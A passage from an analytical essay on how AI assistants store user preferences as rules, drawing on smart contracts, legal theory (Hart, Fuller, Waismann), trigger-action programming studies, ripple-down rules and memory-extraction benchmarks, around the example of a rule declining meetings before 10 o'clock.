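Smart contracts are a closer match for rules that act alone. They are agreements written as code and stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The code transfers payments or goods as soon as its conditions are met. In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, Sklaroff (2017) argues that smart contracts can cost more than ordinary contracts because the parties must define every possible outcome in advance.

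In Sklaroff's example, a supplier delivers poor goods and wants to make up for it by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. With a written contract, the two firms can amend the text or just agree to the change by telephone. With a smart contract, they can make only the changes they built in at the start, and any other change requires a new contract. Sklaroff argues that adding a renegotiation clause would only move the work from when the problem arises to when the firms draft the contract.

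Ordinary contracts avoid much of this work by using deliberately loose terms, which lawyers call standards. A firm that hires a sales agent can't list everything the agent should do, so it asks for "commercially reasonable efforts" and leaves the details to be settled later, if necessary by a court. The drawback is that standards give the parties something to litigate about. Sklaroff thinks they are worth using when the future is hard to predict and a court can judge performance afterwards more easily than the parties can describe it beforehand.

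Sklaroff discusses a dispute between Ripple and R3, two companies that build blockchain products. Under an ordinary contract, R3 was to help Ripple enter the banking market and received an option to buy five billion of Ripple's digital tokens at $0.0085 each. The price rose to about $0.20, which made the option worth roughly a billion dollars, and the companies sued each other over whether R3 had kept its side of the bargain. At least one commentator thought a smart contract would have prevented the dispute. Sklaroff answers that R3 had promised to negotiate in good faith, and that nobody can write good faith as code. This is one case, and his paper makes an argument without measuring costs.

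The comparison with stored preferences also has limits. Sklaroff is writing about public blockchains, where nobody can alter a contract once it is running, whereas a user can edit or delete a preference at any time. Foreseeing cases takes as much effort for preferences as for contracts, but being unable to change course harms the user only when the assistant acts before she finds out.

Even on a public blockchain, people have refused to accept the result of a rule that went badly wrong. Crafa (2022), in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi*, describes the attack on TheDAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. With large sums at stake, investors rejected the strict view that the code is the agreement, which would have meant they had also agreed to its flaw. The affair led to Ethereum's first "hard fork", a change to the blockchain's rules.

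### Overrides, catch-alls and questions

Misfires matter even if the user's current instructions always take precedence over stored rules. That precedence fixes the cases she anticipates. If she tells the assistant to take tomorrow's call from the school, it should do so whatever the rule says. But she can't overrule a refusal she never hears about, and an assistant that declines invitations without telling her will produce many of those.

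Her instruction may also not mention the rule. If she asks for a call with the school "as early as they can manage", she may have forgotten setting a limit, or she may assume it still applies. The assistant has to notice the conflict before it can decide which she meant. It can also learn exceptions from her corrections, but only after the rule has misfired and she has noticed.

Another reply is to add a catch-all, such as "unless the situation is unusual". McCarthy considers the same device in the claim that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. He concedes that, taken literally, the claim is empty, because it amounts to saying that the boat can be used unless it can't. He still finds it useful as a suggestion to make a plan that uses the boat.

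His technique of circumscription turns the catch-all into something a program can work with. The program assumes that the only things preventing the use of the boat are those that follow from the facts it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes this as presuming that a situation contains no more oddities than our knowledge of it requires. For the 10 o'clock rule, the result would be:

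decline(m) if start(m) < 10:00 and not unusual(m)

Here unusual(m) is false unless the stored facts imply that it is true. Nothing in those facts makes the school's call unusual, so the assistant still declines it. In program code, therefore, a catch-all covers only the exceptions somebody has already described. McCarthy says that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that outside puzzles it should count as a conjecture.

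A language model can get more from the same words because it learned things about schools and parents in training that nobody put in the record. But it may not use that information, since models sometimes fail to make sensible exceptions too.

The remaining reply is that the assistant should stop and ask. This lets the person who knows the answer decide, and it needs no list of exceptions. Crafa describes Stipula, a programming language for legal contracts that can leave some decisions to a person. In one example, a customer tries out software under a licence that forbids publishing the results of the trial. The code can't detect whether the customer has published anything, so the contract names an authority who can end the trial and compensate whichever side has suffered a breach. The authority receives a fee of 10% of the price. It can judge what happened, but it can choose only between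 the two remedies that the programmer wrote.

Asking takes up the user's attention, and the hospital figures indicate how much. The Birmingham alerts were in effect questions to the doctor, who agreed with about one in 95 of them. A user who had to confirm every refusal of an early meeting would probably soon approve them all without looking. The assistant therefore has to recognise when the rule may be wrong and ask only then.

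Code can detect some of these situations without understanding them. It could prompt the user whenever her time zone differs from the one in which she stated the preference, which would catch the week in Tokyo. It could also prompt her about any new organiser, though this might include every sales pitch. But if the school has written to her often, these checks wouldn't distinguish its 8:30 call from any other early request from someone who isn't a client.

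## Can users state the conditions that a schema asks for?

An assistant that asks about a doubtful case relies on the user to know the answer. A schema depends even more on her knowledge, because it requires the conditions before any case has come up. A stored condition can be wrong because she didn't yet know it, because she knew it but misstated it in the rule's format, or because nobody asked her and the extracting model filled it in without evidence. These errors may look identical in the records but need different remedies. For example, clearer field labels don't help a user who has never thought about the case.

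### Conditions the user has not thought about yet

If a form had asked the user with the 10 o'clock preference for her exceptions, she would probably have named urgent client matters, since she mentioned those unprompted. She would probably have left out the 8:30 call from her child's school. Until the invitation arrived, she may have had no view on whether such a call was worth interrupting her morning.

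People can say what they want automated when asked. Mattioli and Paternò (2023) collected 204 desired home automations from 34 people with no experience of programming connected devices, or six each. Identifying what they need seems to be harder. *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs* (Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues, 2021) evaluated families' experiences with such toolkits after six weeks. Even with extensive help, the families struggled to identify anything they needed automated except social needs, which came up in every family.

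The problem is more serious in medicine, where people use living wills to say what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in "Enough" (2004) that living wills generally fail. For one to work, a person has to write it, know what she would want, and state it clearly. The document then has to reach the people making the decision, who have to understand and follow it. An assistant's memory depends on much the same steps, from the user's remark to the agent's action.

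Fagerlin and Schneider doubted that people reliably know what they would want. A healthy person has to predict her wishes about an illness she has never had and treatments she can't foresee, and people's answers change over time and with the wording of the question. Adding fields to the form would only require more predictions.

The comparison with living wills makes stored preferences look worse than they are. By the time a living will is needed, the person who wrote it can no longer correct it, whereas the user of a scheduling assistant can usually answer a question the same day. The assistant could therefore leave the exception undefined and ask the user about the school when the school writes. As with the hospital alerts, it is hard to tell which cases are worth asking about.

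### Knowing the preference but writing the wrong rule

The best evidence on misstated conditions comes from *trigger-action programming*, in which people automate a home or an online service by pairing a trigger with an action. IFTTT ("if this then that"), the best-known example, has millions of users. Its rules are much like those in a condition-action schema, and people without programming experience write them.

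Early results were encouraging. Blase Ur and colleagues (2014) asked people what they wanted a smart home to do and had others build rules in an interface like IFTTT's. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) reports that every behaviour that needed programming fitted the trigger-action format, and that users built the rules they were given correctly about 80% of the time. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2023) reports that 77.9% of the behaviours Ur and colleagues analysed needed only one trigger and one action, while 16.9% needed several triggers.

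Huang and Cakmak suspected that people were less sure of what their rules meant than these figures suggest. They distinguished an *event*, which happens at a moment ("the doorbell rings"), from a *state*, which lasts ("it is raining"). They asked 42 people, about half of whom had never programmed, to build rules for five situations in an interface modelled on IFTTT that allowed several triggers at once. The researchers described each desired result, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

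In one task, participants had to write a rule that would email them on days when they got to work on time, with work starting at 9:00. Half wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". This rule combines two events, so it works only for someone who arrives exactly at nine, not for someone who is early. Only 12 of the 42 participants wrote a rule that would work, such as "If it turns 9:00 am and I am currently at work".

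In another task, the heating was to stay off as much as possible unless the outside temperature fell below 40°F. Most participants (33) wrote a rule to turn the heating on, but only six of them also wrote one to turn it off. Some may have assumed that the heating would stop by itself. When Huang and Cakmak later showed the participants a rule that sets the thermostat "if it is snowing", 36% expected it to switch off when the snow stopped.

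The 10 o'clock rule has the same flaw. The user wants a state, mornings without meetings, but the trigger is an event, the arrival of a request. The rule therefore doesn't affect a 9:00 meeting that was already in her calendar when she stated the preference. It may also miss a meeting that a colleague moves from 11:00 to 9:00, if the software doesn't count a change as a new request. A temporary preference also raises the problem from the heating example. If she says "I can start at 8 until the launch", somebody has to store an end date or a second rule that restores the old limit.

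A language model could write these rules for her, and current models would probably handle the email about getting to work on time. But to check the model's work, a user still has to read the rule correctly. In another study, Huang and Cakmak asked 60 people when given rules would take effect. For rules triggered by a single event, 75.8% of the answers were "immediately". For rules triggered by a single state, only 36.7% of the answers were that the action would happen as soon as the state began. Many other participants thought it could happen at any time while the state lasted, so a user can approve a rule and still expect it to do something else.

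Wording can help with this. Andrao and colleagues gave 11 Italian speakers without programming experience 24 everyday scenarios, such as keeping rain out of the house. The participants built each trigger by choosing a conjunction and a verb form, and explained their choices aloud. "As soon as" conveyed a moment and "while" conveyed a duration, but "if" and "when", the usual words in rule forms, were ambiguous. The sample was small and the researchers call the results preliminary, but the findings suggest that an assistant could help by reading the rule back with a clearer conjunction. If it said "As soon as a request arrives for a meeting before 10, I'll decline it", the user might notice that the rule leaves out the meetings she already has.

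Software can also supply some missing triggers. *Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes* (Nandi and Ernst, 2016) describes a technique that analyses a rule's action to work out which triggers the rule needs, preventing errors caused by writing too few. The technique relies on clues in the action about what it depends on, so it could not infer from "decline" that the user makes exceptions for her child's school.

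### Finer rules and the effort of writing them

Some mistakes occur because the form has no place for a distinction the user cares about. In a study of location sharing, Benisch, Kelley and Sadeh tracked 30 people for a week and asked them each day which groups they would have been willing to share their locations with. Most had fairly complex preferences, and privacy settings that could express more distinctions were significantly more efficient.

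Records like these make it possible to separate the limits of a form from the mistakes of the person filling it in. Take a set of cases for which the user has said what she wanted, and write F for all the rules that a form can express. The best accuracy that the form allows is:

ceiling(F) = the largest share of cases that any single rule in F gets right

Adding an optional field can't lower this ceiling, because the user can leave it blank. Suppose the assistant receives 20 requests for early meetings, and the user would want to accept six: three urgent ones from clients, two from the school, and one from a colleague whose client has a problem. Two other requests come from clients but aren't urgent.

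| What the rule can take into account | Cases the best rule gets right |
|---|---|
| start time | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| start time and kind of organiser | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| start time, kind of organiser and urgency | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The colleague's request will be handled wrongly until the form has a field for whom a meeting is for. Each added field also gives the user more to consider. With four kinds of organiser and a yes-or-no field for urgency, there are eight combinations. If the limit can also vary across the five working days, there are 40. She won't need a separate rule for each, but she has to notice which ones matter to her.

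The ceiling describes the best possible rule, and users may write a worse one. *Understanding and capturing people's privacy policies in a mobile social networking application* (2008) describes PeopleFinder, an application in which people wrote rules about who could see their location. They could also review what the application had disclosed. Counting the disclosures that users object to wouldn't by itself show how many mistakes come from the rule format and how many from the people using it.

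More fields will help if the form is too coarse, but if people are already struggling with it, more fields may make their rules worse, even though the form could then express better ones. A designer could identify the problem by computing the best rule the form allows from each user's recorded decisions and comparing it with the rule the user wrote.

### Fields that the model fills with a guess

An assistant that extracts rules from conversation spares the user from filling in a form. But the model then has to guess any values she didn't state, and a wrong guess can have effects that she would find hard to trace.

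The 10 o'clock rule includes a time zone, but the user said only "10". Suppose she said it on a trip to New York, and the model copied the time zone from her phone. The stored limit is then 10:00 in New York, which is usually 15:00 at home in London. When she gets back, the assistant declines almost everything before mid-afternoon. She didn't misstate anything, and if asked, she could have said at once that she meant 10:00 local time, wherever she happened to be.

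The word "urgent" is harder, because the model has to turn it into something the assistant can detect. It might store "the sender has marked the message as high priority". A client who marks every message that way gets through every time. Another client writes, "Could we speak first thing? The site has been odd since last night", and the assistant turns him down. Asking the user one question would settle the time zone but not this, because she could probably judge either message at a glance but might not be able to say what makes a message urgent.

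Some systems are designed to fill gaps in users' rules. *Exploring and Complementing End-Users' Requirements in IoT-enabled Systems* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rules people write for smart homes often cover only part of what they want. It describes a system that uses language models to infer the intention behind these partial rules and derive a fuller set. In the paper's example, a user has a rule that turns on the cooling above 24°C. The system infers that the user also needs a lower limit to be comfortable and prefers the room between 18°C and 24°C, so it adds a rule that turns on the heating below 18°C.

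The reasoning is sensible, and a user who forgot about winter may be grateful for it. But she never mentioned 18, and she may like a cold house or heat it with a wood stove. Li, Xiao and colleagues report that their method raised the rate of completed rules by 43 percentage points over the baselines and cut logical conflicts by more than 21. Neither figure measures whether a particular user would have chosen 18. The system links each rule to the intention it inferred, so she could find out where the number came from.

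Required fields can make guessing worse. Petrov and colleagues recommend them because software can detect an empty one. But software that rejects every record with a gap will reject a correct blank and may accept a plausible guess. The schema therefore needs a value for "the user did not say" that the check accepts. Marking each value as stated or inferred would also help. Zhou and colleagues' system avoids some of these guesses by leaving ambiguous rules inactive.

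Asking the user to confirm a completed rule is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues found in *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application* that giving users ready-made privacy profiles as a starting point for their own settings can influence how much they share. Similarly, a user who sees "urgent = marked high priority" already filled in may accept it because it looks reasonable, even though she would never have suggested it. An open question, such as "How would I know that something is urgent?", is more work for her, but the answer is better evidence of what she meant.

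### Adding exceptions one case at a time

People who can't list their exceptions in advance can often say at once that a particular result is wrong. Paul Compton and colleagues in Australia built on this ability in *ripple-down rules*, a method they developed while maintaining a medical expert system that interpreted laboratory results. They found that specialists were poor at stating the general rules they followed but good at justifying a conclusion about a specific case.

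The method begins with a default and a few rules. Each rule keeps a copy of the case that prompted somebody to write it. When the system gets a new case wrong, it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the rule that produced the wrong result.
2. It compares the new case with the case stored alongside that rule and lists the differences.
3. The user picks a difference that justifies another result.
4. The system makes that difference the condition of a new rule and attaches it, as an exception, to the rule that went wrong.

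Suppose the case stored with the 10 o'clock rule is a colleague's one-hour team meeting at 9:00. The assistant then declines the school's 8:30 call, and the user objects. The assistant shows her what differs: the call starts half an hour earlier, lasts 15 minutes, and comes from the school. She picks the last of these. Some weeks later, the assistant accepts the school's invitation to a fundraising breakfast, and she objects again. After a few more corrections, her rules might look like this:

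```
0      accept
1        except if the meeting starts before 10:00: decline
1.1        except if the organiser is a client and it is urgent: accept
1.2        except if the organiser is the school: accept
1.2.1        except if it is about fundraising: decline
2        except if the meeting starts after 22:00: decline
```

The assistant starts at rule 0 and looks for an exception that applies. If it finds one, it moves to that rule and looks for exceptions there, and it follows the last rule it reaches. For the fundraising breakfast, it moves from rule 0 to 1, then to 1.2 and 1.2.1, so it declines. For the 23:00 call in Tokyo, rule 1 doesn't apply but rule 2 does.

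Unlike the default rules in the previous section, this structure settles conflicts by itself, because an exception always overrides the rule it is attached to. It can also repair under-inclusion. Accepting a meeting is itself a rule, so the user can correct a wrong acceptance, as in Rule 2, in the same way as a wrong refusal.

A correction also has a limited scope. The fundraising exception applies only to requests that have already reached rule 1.2, so it doesn't affect early calls from clients. The stored case, the 9:00 team meeting, still gets the same result as before because the user picks a feature that it lacks.

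She still has to generalise. If she had picked "lasts 15 minutes", the assistant would have begun accepting every short early meeting, and she would have found out only from the next mistake. Choosing between visible differences is easier than answering an open question, but she can still choose wrongly. She may also have to state the same exception twice. If the school rings at 22:30 about a pupil who is ill on a trip, the assistant declines the call under rule 2, because the exception for the school belongs to rule 1.

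The method can offer only differences that the record contains. Suppose a colleague asks for a 9:00 meeting because a client's website is down. If the system stores only the time, length and organiser of a meeting, this request looks the same as the team meeting at 9:00. The user knows why she wants to accept, but the assistant can't offer her reason as a choice until somebody adds a field for it. A language model could read the invitation and propose "concerns a client's problem" as a new field, but this would add another inferred value to the record.

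Not every correction should become a rule, either. The user may accept an early call from the school because her child is starting there this week, then want the old limit back. One case isn't enough to tell whether she meant a standing exception or a decision for that day.

### Deciding whether the rule or its scope was at fault

Ripple-down rules need a person to say that a result was wrong and why. DiscernMem, the system described in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, tries to work out both automatically. It serves teams of AI agents with different roles, where each agent collects behavioural rules from past tasks. When a task goes badly, the stored rule may be faulty, or the agent may have used a sound rule in the wrong place. Rewriting the rule damages it if it was sound, but if it was faulty, limiting it to fewer situations leaves the fault in place wherever the rule still applies.

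After a task q receives its score, the system runs the whole task again twice for each memory m that the team used. One run supplies only that memory, and the other supplies none. The effect of the memory is the difference between the scores:

Δ(q) = score with only m − score with no memory

Scores range from 0 to 1, and the system treats a memory as harmful if Δ is below −0.01. The rerun without any memory is needed because a team can fail for reasons unrelated to the memory, or succeed because one agent made up for another's bad rule.

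A language model then compares the situation with the rule's conditions for use and for avoidance, using only what the agent could see before it acted. If the situation falls outside the rule's scope, the system attributes the failure to the scope and leaves the rule's wording unchanged. It adds a condition for avoidance only if the model can name a concrete, observable exception. If the situation falls within the scope, the model compares the two runs and looks for a specific defect in the rule, such as a missing step. If it finds one, the system edits the rule and tests the new version on the failed task and a few earlier ones. Otherwise, the system keeps the original wording.

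*Remembering Is Not Enough* traces two cases. In one, an agent that reviews answers had a rule that when several directors are listed for a film, it should keep only the one directly credited. The rule had helped with questions about directors, but the agent then applied it to a question about who composed the music for *Step Across the Border*. The agent accepted the correct answer, Fred Frith, when it didn't have the rule, but rejected him when it did because he wasn't the director. The system attributed the error to the rule's scope and kept the rule, which helped with later questions about directors.

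In the other case, a planning task, an agent moved balls between places. Its rule allowed it to drop a ball only if it was carrying the ball and the target was "reachable and valid". The agent could not observe whether a target was valid, so it picked up and dropped the same ball over and over, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.50. The system deleted the clause. The urgency field in the 10 o'clock rule could fail in much the same way if invitations never include information about urgency.

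The measured benefit of these conditions is small. Scores fell by 1.75 points out of 100 on planning and 1.15 on writing code when the system ignored which role a rule belonged to, left the conditions out of the search, and hid them from the agents. All the results come from a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one run per setting.

The overall gain also depends on the baseline. On the planning tasks, DiscernMem scored 29.15, which is 12.76 points higher than a team without memory, but that team's score of 16.39 comes from another paper. DiscernMem's own software scored 26.43 when run without any memories, so by that comparison the memories added only 2.72 points.

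None of these tests involved a user's preferences. The benchmarks scored trivia answers, programs and plans, all of which software can check. Only the user can say whether the assistant should have declined the school's call. The assistant also can't fully rerun the case. It can work out, without sending anything, what it would have done without the 10 o'clock rule, but it can't find out how the school would have responded. *Remembering Is Not Enough* acknowledges that the method needs tasks that software can repeat and score automatically.

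For preferences, the user's judgment would have to replace the score. The assistant might tell her, "I declined the school's call because of your 10 o'clock rule. Was that right?" If she said no, it could ask whether to drop the limit or make an exception for the school. Much of DiscernMem's procedure would still be useful, especially the requirement to name a concrete exception before narrowing a rule. Without it, a model might respond to one complaint by adding "avoid when the meeting is important", which is as hard to apply as "urgent".

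DiscernMem can't correct an overly broad exception because it only adds conditions, and a condition for avoiding a rule always takes precedence, even when the rule would have helped. With ripple-down rules, the user can at least add an exception to the exception, as she did for the fundraising breakfast.

Both methods rely on misfires that have already happened. If a kind of exception comes up in a share p of early requests, and requests are independent, the probability that it hasn't appeared after n early requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it comes up in 1 of every 200 on average, there is about a 37% chance that it hasn't appeared after 200. A user who gets one early request a week would take almost four years to receive 200.

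Learning this way does little harm when a sales pitch or team meeting is declined. But a rare exception may also be the most important one, such as the school calling because her child is hurt.

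## What is lost when a user's wording is replaced by fields?

If the school calls at 8:30 because the user's child is hurt, someone who had read her original sentence would probably put the call through, since a person willing to have her morning interrupted for a client's emergency would surely accept an interruption for her own child's. Code applying the four-line rule would decline the call.

Much of a user's wording can be dropped without harm, but it is worth keeping the parts that help with cases she hadn't thought about or show how much the preference matters to her.

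### Open texture, vagueness and ambiguity

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* in "Verifiability" (1945). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) draws from his paper the definition that a word P has open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of P nor the facts about *a* settle whether P applies.

Waismann imagined saying that there is a cat next door and then watching the creature grow to a gigantic size or come back from the dead. The way people use "cat" does not settle whether it is still one. Even with "gold", which had a precise test in its spectral lines, people could doubt whether the word applied to a substance that passed every test but gave off a new kind of radiation. Waismann thought this happens because people define a word for the situations they need and overlook the others.

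Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague, and a more exact rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. No rule removes open texture, because nobody knows where the next doubt will come from. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that Waismann wrongly treats open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and that his account of vagueness is doubtful. The difference still matters in practice to someone designing a record, because a definition can only remove doubts that someone has already noticed.

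An ambiguous phrase has two or more distinct meanings, and the speaker usually has one of them in mind. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a court case about Maine's overtime law that depended on a missing comma. The law's list of work exempt from overtime pay ended with "packing for shipment or distribution", which left it unclear whether distribution was exempt or only packing for it. The dairy in the case settled with its drivers for $5 million.

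The 10 o'clock sentence contains all three. "Urgent for a client" is ambiguous because either the client or the user could be the one who considers the matter urgent. "Urgent" is also vague, because matters become more pressing by degrees. The third problem arises with "meeting". A colleague might invite the user's assistant to settle a delivery date with the colleague's assistant at 9:00, with no people present. Meetings have always taken up somebody's time, so the ordinary use of the word doesn't settle whether this is one. Shapiro and Roberts quote a similar example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, in which "mother" was clear until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

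### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a similar idea to legal rules. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are doubtful. He calls the clear cases the *core* of the meaning of "vehicle" and the doubtful ones its *penumbra*. People can't decide the doubtful cases by logic, because facts are not "neatly labeled" and someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

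Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose people want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in a park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, yet it isn't obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park forbids it. According to Schauer, Fuller believed Hart was deriving a rule's core from the ordinary meaning of its individual words.

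Fuller's second example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. dozes off sitting upright. Another man settles down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the other man instead without being unfaithful to the law.

The same things happen with a calendar rule. An office manager sends all staff a meeting request for 9:00, just to put "lifts out of service" in their diaries. The rule declines it, although the user isn't expected to attend anything. A colleague writes, "I'll ring you at 9:15 to go through the budget." The rule doesn't run because he hasn't sent a meeting request, but the call is exactly what the user wanted to avoid.

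If Hart is right, a condition field preserves the clear cases and loses only the means of deciding doubtful ones. If Fuller is right, it can get clear cases wrong too. But Fuller also explains why most cases are easy. A park keeper can turn away a noisy car without asking what the rule is for, because the car would spoil the quiet and endanger people on foot. A similar test works for stored preferences. Write R for the reasons the user might plausibly have had, and right(m, r) for the correct response to meeting m if her reason was r. Leaving the reason out of the record does no harm for m if:

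right(m, r) is the same for every r in R

The assistant should decline an hour-long team meeting at 9:00 whether the user sleeps late, writes in the mornings or takes her child to school, so it doesn't need to know which reason applies. The right response to a ten-minute phone call at 9:40 depends on the reason, because the call would interrupt her writing but she could easily take it on the walk back from school. An assistant that doesn't have the reason has to guess whether to accept the call.

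### Strength, reasons and circumstances

A schema could include a field for the strength of a preference, but somebody would have to turn "please" into a value. How much the word means depends on how the user normally talks. If she says "please" in every instruction, it is only good manners, but if she has said it just once, she may be asking for something that matters to her or admitting that it is a lot to ask. The assistant can tell which only if it has kept her wording, in this request and in others, instead of a value such as "strength: medium".

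Other small words show how far a preference extends. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (Tao An, 2026), a user tells a coding assistant, "Please use type hints everywhere." Type hints are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. A model's summary of the conversation records that the user prefers a consistent style with type hints, but drops "everywhere". An assistant relying on the summary might add type hints to new code and leave old code unchanged.

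The user never said why she wants her mornings free, but her exception is a clue. If she is willing to speak to a client at 8:30, she is probably awake by then, so she is less likely to be someone who sleeps late. This clue is still in the exception field, but only a language model could use it, not program code.

Her remarks just before or after the sentence are easier to lose. If she had been complaining that she hadn't written a page all week, the purpose would be fairly clear. If she had been talking about a product launch, the preference might last only until the launch. The AWS format described earlier has a context field that could hold either remark, but the extracting model would have to select it for storage before any difficult case had shown why it mattered.

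### Deciding in advance what counts as urgent

If the record keeps the word "urgent", nobody has to decide what it covers until a message arrives. If code is to fill in a true-or-false field, somebody has to write a test when the preference is stored. For example:

urgent(m) = true if the client needs an answer before 10:00 that day

This test is more reasonable than the "high priority" test described earlier, but it will also miss some cases. Suppose that three months later a client asks for an early call because a newspaper will print a damaging story about his company the next day. He doesn't need an answer before 10:00, so the assistant declines. It applied a test that the extracting model wrote before the story existed, and nobody judged whether the story could wait.

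Dey and Viradecha (2026) make a similar criticism of extraction in general in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*. When the model writes a record, it has to decide what will matter to a later reader, which they consider impossible for open-ended conversations. With a word like "urgent", the model also has to decide what the word will mean.

A system can use a true-or-false field without fixing in advance what a word like "urgent" means. It can store the user's word and have a model set the field for each new message, which is as reliable as the model's judgement. The field still loses information, because "true" covers both a client whose website has crashed and one who would like a contract signed by noon. If both want the only free slot at 8:30, a program that sees only the field can't tell which client needs it more.

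One clear advantage of deciding early is that the user can read a written test on the day she approves it and object before it affects anyone, which she can't do with a judgement the model hasn't made yet.

### Turning law into software

People who write laws as program code face the same choice on a larger scale. Wiles considers tax software the clearest success so far. Its inputs are mostly numbers, its reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and the facts are already in digital form. Illegal results still occur, mostly because people manipulate how real events are assigned to accounting categories.

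Heydari and Leowald (2026) draw a similar line in *Closing the Loop*. They think software can fully verify deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules, but not standards such as reasonableness or proportionality. For those standards, their proposed system would check only that an argument covers every required step and that the steps follow from each other, so people could still dispute the premises. By this division, "before 10" can become code once somebody has settled the time zone, while "urgent" still requires judgement.

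Catala, a programming language for law that Heydari and Leowald build on, has a way to avoid forcing an answer. Like the default rules described earlier, a Catala program states a general rule and its exceptions:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program returns its result.
- If no exception applies and the general rule's condition holds, the program returns the general result.
- If two or more exceptions apply, it reports a conflict.
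- If neither the general condition nor any exception holds, it reports a gap.

Heydari and Leowald treat a conflict as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and needs interpretation. An assistant that worked this way could tell the user that two of her exceptions clash, instead of silently picking one. It would not detect a bad definition of "urgent", because such a definition produces a definite answer and no error.

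Translation can also introduce mistakes that are hard to notice. Wiles asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four English legal statements into a formal language for obligations and permissions. Three translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. Two imposed an obligation on the wrong people, even though one included a comment that stated the right result. The third checked compliance with the wrong geometry.

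Four statements are too few to give an error rate, and current models would probably do better. The test is still useful because it shows that running the code can fail to expose mistakes. Heydari and Leowald cite a more encouraging study, in which GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8% of the time. But code can follow the language's grammar and still misstate the law, so this figure only partly addresses the problem.

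A faithful translation can be too complicated to use. Wiles discusses the statement that people who aren't wearing a tie or who are blond ought to leave the room. Its full formal version needs eight variables, covering the person, the time, the tie and several states of affairs, such as being blond. Wiles accepts that the formula is faithful but doubts that any lawyer would write it. A user checking her own preferences is unlikely to want to read it.

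### Original text compared with extracted records

An's main experiment measured how much extraction hurts a system's answers to questions about old conversations. The search method, answering model and judging model stayed the same, and only what the system stored changed. One version stored the conversation word for word, in overlapping chunks of up to 512 characters. The other stored items that GPT-4o-mini extracted, such as decisions, reminders and key facts, each with a supporting quotation.

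The questions came from LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, two benchmarks built on long conversations that models generated and people checked. In a smaller additional test, An used an agent that keeps recent turns in its working memory and moves older ones to a searchable archive. Another comparison used Mem0's own software instead of An's extractor, on a wider set of LoCoMo questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

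| Test | Questions | Original text | Extracted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 699 | 43.9 | 28.0 |
| LongMemEval-S | 500 | 67.4 | 45.4 |
| LoCoMo, agent with an archive | 699 | 24.0 | 13.2 |
| LoCoMo, Mem0's software | 1,540 | 69.9 | 54.7 |

Lost wording accounts for only part of the gap, because the chunks were also longer than the extracted items. To separate the two effects, An stored the original text in short pieces of whole sentences. When the model received the same amount of text from short pieces as from chunks, the short pieces scored 36.2% and the chunks 42.8%, while the extracted items scored 26.5%. Length therefore explains 6.6 points of the 16.3-point gap between chunks and extracted items, and An attributes most of the rest to lost wording.

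Some of the wording can be removed with little loss, though. An also shortened the text with a tool that removes less informative words. Keeping 75% of the text gave almost the same accuracy as keeping all of it (46.9% versus 47.4%), but keeping half reduced accuracy to 36.9%.

An also found that the extracting model often missed facts that speakers implied without stating, such as that one of them was single. It also missed feelings and casual references to time, such as "last Tuesday", and it sometimes missed negative preferences or inverted them. An gives no count of these errors, but an inverted preference is especially harmful. If the 10 o'clock preference became "prefers meetings before 10", the assistant would book the meetings the user wanted to avoid.

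These results measure recall of conversations, not whether an assistant follows preferences. A typical question asks when somebody joined a support group. The experiments did not test personalisation. Original wording might matter more for preferences, since their meaning can depend on small words like "unless". It might also matter less, since in the experiment with the forgotten allergies a plain statement of the preference often worked where the original passage had not.

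Extraction also did better in two of An's tests. In one, every fact in the invented conversations fitted exactly one type of extracted item, and questions required combining several facts. The system that used extracted items passed 81.0% of these questions, while those that stored original text passed between 24.5% and 55.5%. This suggests that fields suit the parts of a preference that match them, such as an earliest start time of 10:00. The other test used 446 questions whose answers were not in the conversations. The system declined to answer 15.0% of them with extracted items and 6.5% with original text, because the text often contained a misleading passage.

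Extraction may be improving, although An found that a stronger extracting model, GPT-4o, made almost no difference on a smaller set of questions. Dey and Viradecha report that a new algorithm raised Mem0's LongMemEval score from about 49% to 93.4% in April 2026. They compare this with MemPalace, which scored 96.6% when it stored conversations word for word and 84.2% when it stored compressed summaries.

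The MemPalace figures count a search as successful if any of the first five results comes from the right conversation. MemPalace answered only about 67% of the questions correctly, so the 96.6% may not be comparable with Mem0's score. An's results show that one common way of extracting facts loses a lot, but a better extractor might lose much less.

### When asking the user to be precise helps her

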